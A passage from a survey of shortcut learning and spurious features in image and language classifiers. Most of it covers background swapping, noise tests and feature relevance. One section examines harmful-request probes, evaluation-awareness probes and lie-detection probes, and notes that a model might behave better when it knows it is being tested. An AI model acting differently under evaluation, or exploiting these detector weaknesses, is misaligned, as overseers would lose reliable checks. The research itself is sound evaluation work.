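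Average accuracy over random backgrounds is also a poor guide to the worst case. Xiao and colleagues tried many backgrounds with each object, and for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a nine-class network predict the background's class. The most misleading insect backgrounds made the network classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% comes from a deliberate search, so it does not contradict an accuracy of about 76% on random backgrounds.

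Their estimate that networks need the background to classify about 35% of images is less reliable. It counts images that a network classified correctly in the original but wrongly on a random background, so it includes errors caused by the pasting. The network used for the estimate was 86.0% accurate on originals, 73.8% on same-class backgrounds and 53.6% on random ones. More than a third of the drop in accuracy occurred while the background still matched the class.

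### Training on random backgrounds

If a network relies on backgrounds because they predict the class in its training data, training on random backgrounds should reduce that reliance. Xiao and colleagues trained the same network architecture on several altered versions of their smaller training set (about 45,000 images). In one version, each object appeared on a background from the next class in a fixed order, so the background for a given class always matched the same wrong class. The table shows accuracies in per cent.

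| Training images | Originals | Same-class background | Random background | Next-class background | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Same-class background | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Random background | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Next-class background | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |

The network trained on random backgrounds performs almost as a classifier using the intended rule would on both tests. Its accuracy hardly depends on the object's background, and it scores just above chance on backgrounds alone. On random backgrounds, it scored 18 points higher than the network trained on original images.

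It also lost 12.7 points on the originals. Most of this loss seems to come from training on pasted images, because the network trained on same-class backgrounds lost 10.9 points, scoring 75.0%, even though its training images kept the link between background and class. The missing background information seems to account for less than two points. Cleaner pasting might recover much of the loss.

The remaining 14.6% may not come from the background either. The repeated strips show roughly how large the removed rectangle was, and large objects are more common in some classes than in others. Xiao and colleagues checked this with a network trained only on objects against plain black, and it still scored 22.6% on the background-only images. In another version of the test, they blacked out the object along its outline instead of removing a rectangle, and the network trained on random backgrounds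 scored 26.7%. This is not a fault, because the outline is a salient feature that remained in the images.

The network trained on next-class backgrounds scored 8.2% on backgrounds alone, which is below chance. It had learned to match each background with the previous class in the order, so it used the background to rule out the right answer. A tester who looked only for scores above chance would have passed the network.

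Later methods automate the swapping. *AutoBackSwap*, from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), trains a second network to separate objects from backgrounds and then makes new training images from the parts. The paper tests it on photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water, and scores each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. When the training data contained no land birds on water and no water birds on land, *AutoBackSwap* beat the next best method by 44.3% on this score.

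### Noise in part of the image

Swapping backgrounds requires the tester to suspect the background. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for spurious cues without naming them first. They used a network whose internal units tend to respond to things people can recognise, and picked the five most influential units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. Paid workers saw the five images that activated each unit most, with the relevant region highlighted, and judged whether that region belonged to the main object. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 units, spread over 93 classes, were spurious because they responded to something else, such as a separate object or the background. All five units were spurious for the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

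The activation of each unit also shows where in an image its feature appears. Singla and Feizi used this to mark core regions, which belong to the object, and spurious regions in 52,521 images. They then added random noise to one kind of region at a time:

altered image = original + σ × (noise × mask)

The mask is close to 1 inside the region and close to 0 outside it, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Noise in the spurious regions corresponds to a counterexample, and noise in the core regions to a random example. The correspondence is loose because people can still recognise everything in the picture at the most frequently used strength, σ = 0.25. A classifier that follows the intended rule therefore need not fall to chance when the noise covers the core region, so the useful comparison is between the drop in accuracy from core noise and the drop from spurious noise.

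For some classes this comparison gave the opposite of the intended result. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Spurious-region noise could also affect classes with the same standard accuracy very differently. The network recognised every ostrich and every triumphal arch in the unaltered images, but when this noise was very strong, its accuracy was still about 40% for arches and almost zero for ostriches.

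The drake result shows that the network's answer depends on the water. It is weaker evidence that the network ignores the duck, because noise on the head leaves the body visible. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in some spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise in some core region. That count may overstate the problem, because it includes any class whose most damaging spurious region exceeds its least damaging core region by that margin. Differences in the amount of noise probably don't explain the pattern, which was similar when Singla and Feizi equalised the amount.

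Averaged over classes, noise in the core and spurious regions caused similar drops in all four networks they tested. They conclude that these networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. But for each feature, they chose the 65 images in which it was most active rather than a random sample, so the spurious cues were unusually prominent. A follow-up from the same group, *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022), added noise to whole objects and whole backgrounds and found that models are more sensitive to the object on average. Cases like the drake occur in accurate models, but they are exceptions.

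### Newer vision models

Newer image models generally do better on changed backgrounds, though all of them still lose accuracy. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) pasted ImageNet objects onto photographs of other scenes, textures and abstract backgrounds such as plain white or noise. Their supplement lists results for 13 models. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 61.5% to 47.1% on abstract backgrounds and 39.1% on real ones. ConvNeXt-L, a much newer convolutional network, fell from 87.2% to 85.7% and 82.3%. But the large vision transformer ViT-L lost 12.3 points on real backgrounds, while the older ResNet-152 lost 9.3. These drops include any accuracy lost to the pasting itself, so they cannot be compared directly with Xiao and colleagues' background gap.

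Several recent studies report that gap. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trained a simple nine-class classifier on the features from each of three models that learn from captioned images. Its own model scored 96.96% on the originals, 91.01% on same-class backgrounds and 79.75% on random ones. Its accuracy fell the least of the three on both altered sets, which the study takes as a sign of robustness. The background gap, the difference between the two drops, is 11.3 points for this model, 11.1 for SigLIP and 12.1 for InfoNCE. By that measure the three are practically tied, and only a little better than the nine-class ResNet-50 from 2020, which had a gap of 14.3.

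More training data does not necessarily help. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a transformer trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, had a larger gap than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The study's own model, which finds the object and hides the rest of the image before classifying, had the smallest gap, 2.4 points. Hiding the background early matters because a network that processes the whole image can carry information about the background into its description of the object. On a test with birds on altered backgrounds, models that removed the background only after this processing scored no higher than about 76%, even with perfect outlines of the birds, while the new model scored 86.2%.

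### Detectors of harmful requests

Researchers have recently applied both tests to classifiers meant to make language models safer. Many of these are probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input and predict, for instance, whether a user's request is harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on collections of harmful and harmless requests. The probes' standard accuracy was above 98%.

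Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful request by replacing only the dangerous parts, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new version as harmless, and they score that as the right answer. One probe scored 24.4%, which means it still flagged 75.6% of the requests. Across three language models and four collections, probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions.

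This test differs slightly from a standard random-example test because the replacement belongs to the other class instead of carrying no information. If the probe has learned the intended rule, it should therefore flag almost none of the new requests, rather than half.

In another step of the experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, keeping their meaning but changing their phrasing. On two of the collections, the share that probes flagged fell from between 64% and 79% to between 0% and 17%. The original phrasing had therefore triggered most of the flags, and it is unlikely that the probes were detecting harm left in the rewritten requests. Single words could also trigger flags. Probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process".

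The opposite test keeps the harm and changes the phrasing. Wang and colleagues ran a less precise version of this test, using harmful requests from collections that the probes had not been trained on. The probes recognised between 0% and 43% of these requests, but correctly classified 79% to 95% of harmless requests from a new collection. They mostly classified anything that did not resemble the harmful requests in their training data as harmless, rather than answering at random.

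Together, the results are consistent with the probes relying on phrasing, since they flagged most harmless requests in familiar wording and missed most harmful ones in unfamiliar wording. The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because they used probes with different training data, and a new collection can differ in topic as well as style. Three of the language models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether a request was harmful, so the probes had failed to pick up a distinction that the models could make.

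Other probes are meant to detect whether a language model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Developers want to know this because a model might behave better when it is being tested. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with chat messages, so the format predicts the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) combines each format with each purpose to make four sets of prompts: tests in benchmark format, tests in casual format, ordinary requests in casual format and ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions. On the casual tests and the rewritten requests, a probe that follows the format gives the opposite answer from one that follows the purpose. Ordinary probes mainly followed the format, according to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). A probe trained on pairs that broke the link between format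 and purpose did respond to the purpose.

### Lie detectors

Lie-detection probes have a similar problem. Developers often produce the training lies by instructing a language model to be dishonest, so a probe can learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes and a new one on statements that language models made while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each question, the model also gave a true answer as an ordinary assistant. The full collection has 8,916 answers from three models.

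In the original conversations, the instruction to play a character appears only with false answers, so it predicts the label perfectly. To make counterexamples, the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction. They also built a test in which the true answer always broke a formatting rule and the false one obeyed it. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]". The table gives the AUC for six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe ranked every true answer above every false one.

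| What the probe was trained on | Original instructions | Same instruction for both | True answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
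| True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes look about equally good on the original conversations. When the conversations shared the same instruction, the two probes whose training data paired lies with an instruction to lie fell below 0.5, while the two trained on true and false statements under similar prompts barely changed.

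A probe that used only the instruction would score 0.5 once both answers shared it, so scores of 0.438 and 0.328 need another explanation. In this test, the true answer disobeys the instruction to play the character, and the model would have been unlikely to give it. A probe that scores obedient or likely answers as true will therefore rank the false answer above the true one. The formatting test supports this explanation. Even the probes that were stable under a shared instruction scored close to zero on it, because they had learned to associate truth with following instructions.

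The new probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to break that association. Its score of 0.976 when both answers shared an instruction is better evidence, because its training data included no such characters. But a probe can pass the tests for known cues and still do badly on the shared-instruction test. On another model, Gemma 4, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three tests for specific cues but scored only 0.171 when both answers shared an instruction.

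Two of the probes in the table, the ones trained on honesty instructions and on role-play, come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *Position* (2026) tested probes from the same work on the opposite kind of case, texts that look deceptive but involve no intent to deceive. Some were sarcastic, some came from a game of giving only wrong answers, and in others the model translated a deceptive line or rehearsed it as an actor. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive, which suggests that they respond to surface features of the text.

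However, the two studies label false statements made in character differently. *Position* includes characters such as a medieval peasant among its honest texts, because a character's false beliefs are not an attempt to mislead, and it counts a flag as an error. Von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false statements as lies, because the model contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant, and they count a missing flag as an error. A probe that flagged every falsehood spoken in character would do well on von Klinski and colleagues' test and badly on the one in *Position*.

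## Who decides which features are irrelevant, and where the division fails

Both lie-detector studies required a decision about whether a false statement made in character is a lie. Every counterexample and random example depends on a similar decision, because the tester has to divide the input into salient and irrelevant features before randomising either. The prediction that a good classifier keeps its accuracy on counterexamples also assumes that the randomised features don't affect the correct label.

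Researchers justify the division in different ways. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. Some papers gave more than one. The most common reason was that the correlation might not hold on new data (44% of papers). Others were that the feature was irrelevant to the task (36%), that using it could cause harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%). Only 4% of papers gave the lack of a causal link as a reason, although statisticians usually define a spurious correlation as a non-causal one.

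### Judgement, cause and deployment

The simplest way to decide which features are irrelevant is to ask people, as Singla and Feizi did when they had workers vote on whether a highlighted region belonged to the main object. *SpurLens* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4 instead. The method prompts GPT-4 to list things that often appear in pictures of a class, and keeps a candidate only if GPT-4 answers that it can exist without the class, is not part of it and does not nearly always come with it. Water meets these conditions for the class "fish", so the method would treat it as a possible spurious cue.

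Which features count as irrelevant depends on which labels are available. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has classes for "tench", "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as salient. If there were an "angler" class and the photograph belonged to it, the person would be salient and the fish would be part of the context.

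Under a causal criterion, a feature is irrelevant if changing it and nothing else would leave the right label the same. A cow moved from a pasture to a desert is still a cow, not a camel, so the pasture is irrelevant. This criterion suits counterexamples because the tester makes this kind of change and keeps the old label. But ordinary training data contain no such interventions, so someone usually has to judge what the label would have been.

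Occasionally the task itself determines which features are irrelevant, so nobody has to judge. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict how likely one search algorithm is to beat another at finding a function's lowest value. The models' inputs were statistics about the function's values at sampled points. Both algorithms use only the order of those values, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving the order cannot affect which one wins. Yet it lowered one model's R², a measure of how much of the variation in results a model predicts, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model that used only statistics unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 with and without it. For algorithms that use the values themselves, the same stretching can change which one wins, so a drop in R² might mean only that the model failed to follow that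 change.

A third criterion is whether the feature will still predict the label where people use the classifier. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify which conditions they mean, and no correlation holds under all possible conditions. They describe a network for detecting pneumonia that relied on a metal token in the corner of chest X-rays. Technicians at different hospitals placed the token slightly differently, so it indicated the hospital, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. The token may keep predicting the disease for years at those hospitals but could be useless at a new one.

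The criteria conflict in the case of moonlight and tides. As Bell and Wang explain, the phase of the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the tidal range, the difference between high and low water. Suppose a classifier uses brightness to predict whether the range will be large. The largest tides come around full and new moon, so it would predict a large range for the brightest and the darkest nights. Lighting the night with a floodlight would not change the tides, so by the causal criterion the classifier uses a shortcut. By the deployment criterion brightness is a good feature, since the moon will continue to affect both. Human judgement could vary, because a sailor might accept the cue and someone who knew nothing about tides might dismiss it as a coincidence. Shuffling brightness between nights would reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance, but whether this is a fault depends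 on the criterion.

People may also want a classifier to ignore a stable correlation. Abusive comments online often target minorities, so words such as "gay" predict abuse and will probably continue to do so. A classifier that relies on these words will flag harmless comments by and about the people it should protect.

### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature can also be a poor basis for a decision by itself and still affect the right answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two quantities from the theory of causation to separate such features from irrelevant ones. For a feature with the value x and a label y, they define:

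Probability of necessity (PN) = P(the label would not be y if the feature were changed, given that the feature is x and the label is y)

Probability of sufficiency (PS) = P(the label would be y if the feature were set to x, given that the feature is not x and the label is not y)

In both definitions, the rest of the text stays the same. "Changed" means replaced by a random alternative that fits the sentence. Both probabilities depend on the surrounding text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over the contexts where they apply.

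A director's name in a film review has low PN and low PS. Removing "Spielberg" from a sentence that calls his new film brilliant leaves the review positive, and adding the name to a negative review does not make it positive. By contrast, consider an inference item whose premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and whose hypothesis, "The differential will not grow," contradicts it. Replacing "not" with another word will probably change the label, so "not" has high PN. But its PS is low, because adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often fails to produce a contradiction.

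A feature that usually matters can be irrelevant in a particular example, and vice versa. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the two still contradict each other after "not" is removed. A film's title is usually irrelevant to a review's sentiment, but it matters in a review that calls another film as good as *Titanic*.

Joshi and colleagues call any feature with a probability of sufficiency (PS) below 1 spurious to some degree, and concede that this may cover every feature in language. In practice, the features differ in their probability of necessity (PN). The researchers estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and labelling the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. If each figure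 comes from 20 examples, the 95% margin on the negation estimate is about 0.18 either way, which is small enough to separate negation from punctuation.

A tester who randomises "not" but keeps the old labels therefore makes faulty counterexamples. With a PN of 0.8, replacing "not" in contradictions that contain it would change the correct label of about 80% of them. A perfect classifier would score only about 20% against the old labels, while one that always answered "contradiction" would score 100%. The proof that a good classifier keeps its standard accuracy does not apply, because the correct labels have changed.

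Relabelling the altered items would fix the scoring, but the test would then measure whether the classifier responds to "not", when the original worry was that it responds only to "not". To find out whether the word is enough to produce the classifier's answer, a tester has to keep the word and change its context.

### Two test sets for word overlap

Changing the context brings in new features, and these can affect the result as much as the cue does. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap. A hypothesis that reuses the premise's words often follows from it, as "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor." A model might therefore answer "entailment" whenever the overlap is high. To check, they trained two language models on MNLI, a large collection of inference items, and tested them on two sets of items with high overlap. The first was HANS, which was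 built for this purpose and in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The second was made up of MNLI items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
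| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large wrongly answered "entailment" for 43.8% of the non-entailment items from HANS, but for only 6.4% of those from MNLI. A tester who used only HANS would have concluded that the model relies heavily on overlap, while one who used only the MNLI items would have seen little sign of this. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to constructions that are common in HANS and rare in MNLI, including the passive voice and words such as "probably". For example, "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not imply that the artists saw the authors.

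Unfamiliar grammar probably doesn't explain all of the errors. A model that guessed evenly among entailment, contradiction and neutral would get about two thirds of the non-entailment items right, but BERT-base got 12.9%, so it leaned strongly towards "entailment" on HANS. Perhaps it relies on overlap when it cannot analyse a sentence, which would fit its much better score on familiar constructions. The difference between complete overlap and 80% overlap could also contribute.

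Necessary features also complicate attempts to repair a classifier. Joshi and colleagues trained models only on high-overlap items, with the labels balanced so that overlap did not predict them, and tested the models on low-overlap items. Accuracy was still poor, especially on entailment. The two kinds of item require different abilities. For a high-overlap item whose premise and hypothesis differ only in that one has "whole" and the other "entire", a model needs only to know that the words are synonyms, but a low-overlap item may require the world knowledge to infer that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place. When Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with items that ended in "!!" and items that did not, accuracy barely differed between the groups. Unequal accuracy across groups is thus a warning sign for an irrelevant feature but may be harmless for a necessary one.

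In one experiment, erasing the punctuation feature from a model's internal representation hardly changed accuracy on the main task, but erasing overlap caused a large drop on the non-entailment items with high overlap. A model must represent a necessary feature to combine it with others, so finding that feature with a probe is not evidence of a shortcut.

In one artificial task, each input is a sequence of ten symbols, and its label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or a 2 is present, but not both. Removing the 2 always reverses the correct label. Yet the researchers could arrange the data so that knowing only whether a sequence contained a 2 gave no information about its label.

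### Informativeness and invariance

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares two accounts of spurious correlation. In the first, Gardner and colleagues argue that any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a language task. Context can reverse the meaning of any word, so a classifier that can predict the label from one word is exploiting a habit of the people who wrote the texts. On this account, a word is harmless only if it is uninformative by itself. The second account is causal. It treats a correlation between a feature and the label as spurious if the label is invariant to the feature, meaning that changing the feature never changes the right label.

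Eisenstein compares the accounts with a miniature language of restaurant reviews. Each review names a food, then has a verb such as "is" or "isn't", then an adjective such as "delicious" or "disappointing". Pizza and sushi are equally common, and so are positive and negative reviews. A number α between −1 and 1 determines how far reviewers prefer pizza:

P(positive review | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

If α is 0.8, then 90% of pizza reviews are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review doesn't change its sentiment, so the label is invariant to the food even though the food predicts the label. Both accounts treat this correlation as spurious.

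The two accounts classify the word "delicious" differently. Suppose 10% of the reviews of each kind use negation, such as "isn't disappointing" in a positive review and "isn't delicious" in a negative one. Positive adjectives then appear in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. This correlation is as spurious as the one with pizza under the first account, but it is legitimate under the second because changing the adjective changes the sentiment.

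If half the positive reviews and half the negative reviews use negation, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment alone. Together they still determine it, since changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the sentiment of any review. A tester who took "uninformative" to mean "irrelevant" would randomise these words and leave some reviews with the wrong label.

| Feature | Does it predict the label alone? | Can changing it change the label? |
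|---|---|---|
| The food, if reviewers prefer pizza | Yes | No |
| The adjective, if negation is rare | Yes | Yes |
| The verb, if negation is equally common in both kinds of review | No | Yes |

Even in this tiny language, every word is uninformative only if α is exactly 0 and negation occurs in exactly half of each kind of review. Real texts will almost never meet these conditions, so nearly every word is objectionable under the first account. That account is still a useful warning that a classifier that relies on negation being rare will fail on texts where it is common. But Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that predict the label and to which the label is invariant, which a tester can randomise without changing the right answer.

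Labelled data can be used to measure whether a word predicts the label, but deciding whether the label should stay the same when the word changes requires knowledge of the task. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires such knowledge. Even with it, the causal account does not distinguish "isn't" from "delicious", although many people would say that only "delicious" expresses an opinion.

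### Context as evidence

Researchers treat the background as irrelevant more often than any other feature of photographs, but some object. Like classifiers, people guess "fish" when they see an underwater scene with the animal hidden, and they would often be right. Above-chance accuracy on random examples may therefore show only that a classifier makes sensible use of the remaining evidence.

Experiments confirm that people use context. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) cites many experiments in which people detected objects faster and more accurately against familiar backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues showed volunteers photographs with the objects blacked out and asked them to choose among 127 classes. They chose correctly 18.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance. A network trained on such pictures scored 41.7%. When only the object was visible, the volunteers scored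 81.3% and a network trained on objects scored 75.3%. People would therefore fail a test that required them to score no better than chance when the object is hidden. The experiment does not show how well people could learn to use backgrounds, because the volunteers had no comparable training on blacked-out pictures.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling all links between objects and backgrounds spurious. In one of their examples, a particular dog is nearly impossible to identify without seeing its owners in the photograph. In another, a spectacled bear's facial markings are partly hidden, and the setting helps to identify the species. They also cite an experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong.

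The usual reply is that context should help when the object is unclear but should not override an object that is plainly visible. Probability theory supports this. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and that the animal's appearance and the background are independent given the class. In a clear picture of a cow in a desert, the animal's appearance might favour a cow by 1,000 to 1 and the background might favour a camel by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 50 to 1 in favour of a cow, so an ideal observer would answer "cow". If the animal is blurred and its appearance favours a cow by only 4 to 1, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of a camel, and the ideal observer would answer "camel".

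Such an observer would score above chance when the tester erases the object. It would lose some accuracy on counterexamples with blurred objects, but almost none on those with clear objects. Above-chance accuracy on erased inputs is therefore weak evidence of a fault, while errors on clear objects with conflicting backgrounds are much stronger evidence. A tester can distinguish this observer from a faulty classifier by using only objects that people recognise with the background removed. Xiao and colleagues note that people easily recognise most ImageNet objects, and conclude that the networks they tested appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do. Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people's answers much less than those of networks.

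The observer's 20-to-1 odds also come from past photographs. If the classifier will be used where farmers keep cows in the desert, those odds are wrong, and even the blurred picture should get a different answer. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) calls context a double-edged sword because correlations that help in training may fail later.

Janouskova and colleagues built a method that finds the object, classifies both the cropped object and the whole picture, and usually accepts the more confident answer, with an adjustment for how clearly the crop shows a complete object. For one picture, the method classified the crop as "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole picture as "car" with 80%, so it correctly answered "car". For another, it classified the crop as "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture as "tennis ball" with 89%, and correctly answered "apple". The method depends on reliable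 confidences, and a network can be confidently wrong about a crop.

Some evidence suggests that context overrides information about the object that a network has already extracted. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches and combines them into a single answer. In some composites that it misclassified, many of the patches, read separately, indicated the right object. Giving these patches more influence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the images they analysed. However, most of the extra errors on dissimilar backgrounds came from composites in which few patches indicated the object, so overriding explains only part of the problem.

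### Predictive features that people cannot see

Human judgement is least useful for features that people cannot perceive. The best-known cases come from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a network's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these images exploit patterns that do predict the label, although researchers had often regarded them as oddities of the networks.

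They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image x, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

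To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then labeled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for chance. The training images were in effect random examples, because what people could see in them had almost no relation to their labels. In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". The new network scored 43.7%, whereas a network that had learned from visible features would call ordinary dogs cats and score close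 to zero.

A small amount of visible information leaked into the labels in the first version, but this cannot explain the second result, because the visible features in the second version predicted the wrong class. The experiment is more conclusive than Carter and colleagues' work with pixel subsets, in which a network selected the pixels in both the training and test images. The test photographs in this experiment were unaltered, so the invisible patterns must occur in ordinary photographs and predict their classes.

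Whether a classifier makes an error by using features that people cannot see depends on the criterion. These features are acceptable by the deployment criterion, unless someone may tamper with the images, because they still predict the label on new photographs of the same kind. They are irrelevant to CIFAR-10 by the causal criterion, because people assigned the labels by looking, and a change that nobody can see would not have changed their answers. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists sensitivity to adversarial changes as one of three current definitions of a shortcut, along with failure on new data and the lack of a causal link. Ilyas and colleagues reject the idea that such features are inherently wrong. They argue that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern, and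 that the distinction reflects a human notion of which images are similar.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features if they could recognise them. The answer probably differs from feature to feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are bound up with meaningful patterns from those that are independent artifacts of the dataset. A faint pattern that forms part of the texture of fur is evidence about the animal, even if people notice only the fur, whereas one left by a particular camera is a spurious cue. Both would raise accuracy on an ordinary test set, but testing on photographs from other cameras could distinguish them. Some adversarial examples use no predictive feature at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes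 them to blind spots in a particular network, so they are errors by every criterion.

Which features are irrelevant also depends on where the labels come from. If a biopsy determines whether a skin lesion is cancerous, the label does not depend on what anyone can see in the photograph, so a pattern too faint for a dermatologist to notice could be a sign of the disease. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance instead of matching it. A tester who classed the pattern as irrelevant because doctors cannot see it would count that improvement as a fault.

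## When the altered inputs themselves cause the result

Altering an input can change more than the tester intended, even when everyone agrees on which features are irrelevant. The proof that a classifier with the intended rule keeps its accuracy on counterexamples assumes that the classifier uses only the salient features on every possible input, and that the tester left those features intact. A trained network may classify every natural photograph by the animal and still fail on a composite, because its training did not determine how it should handle composites. Cutting out the animal can also damage it, for instance by clipping an ear or leaving a hard line around the legs.

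Accuracy on counterexamples can fall because the classifier has lost a cue it relied on or because the alteration itself causes errors. Xiao and colleagues separate these causes by pasting objects onto backgrounds from the same class. The unusual grammar in HANS suggests that the two causes can also be confused when sentences are altered.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes an extreme case, in which blanking out any small part of a picture made convolutional networks give the wrong class. The networks seemed to rely on the pattern of blanks instead of the rest of the picture. One partly blanked picture of a flatworm was labelled "crossword puzzle", which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers fairly reasonable given the blanks. A vision transformer kept its original answer or gave another that fit the visible parts.

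On random examples, confusion caused by the alteration can hide a shortcut. Suppose a network recognises fish by the water around them. If the tester blanks out the fish and the blank patch makes the network answer "crossword puzzle", its accuracy falls to chance, as it would if the network had learned the intended rule, even though it relies on the water in every natural picture.

### Traces left by erasing

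Erasing can also raise accuracy on random examples, because the erased area may itself indicate the label, as it seems to have done in Xiao and colleagues' background-only images. Suppose the tester covers each animal with a box, and the animal fills more than a third of the picture in 90% of elephant photographs and 10% of bird photographs. A classifier that answers "elephant" whenever the box is that large, and "bird" otherwise, will score 90% without using the background.

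Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied tests that remove the pixels a classifier supposedly relies on and measure how its accuracy changes. They found that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results because it reveals information about the class. Retraining on the erased images does not solve this problem, because the network can learn to link the gap's shape to the label (*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, 2024). Partial-input baselines are therefore more prone to this problem than existing classifiers, which were not trained on inputs with gaps.

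To reduce leakage, a tester can make the gap hard to find or give every image the same box. Rong and colleagues hide the gap by estimating the missing pixels from their neighbours and adding some noise, a method that *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses. A tester can also measure the leakage by training a classifier on the outlines of the gaps alone. If that classifier scores 90%, as it would with the elephants and birds, then a partial-input baseline that scores 90% is no evidence that the background predicts the label.

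### Shuffling features that go together

Shuffling leaves no gaps, but it can produce combinations that never occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose inputs include a person's sex and whether the person is pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy feature tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model had little or no training data on pregnant men, so its answers about them are extrapolations.

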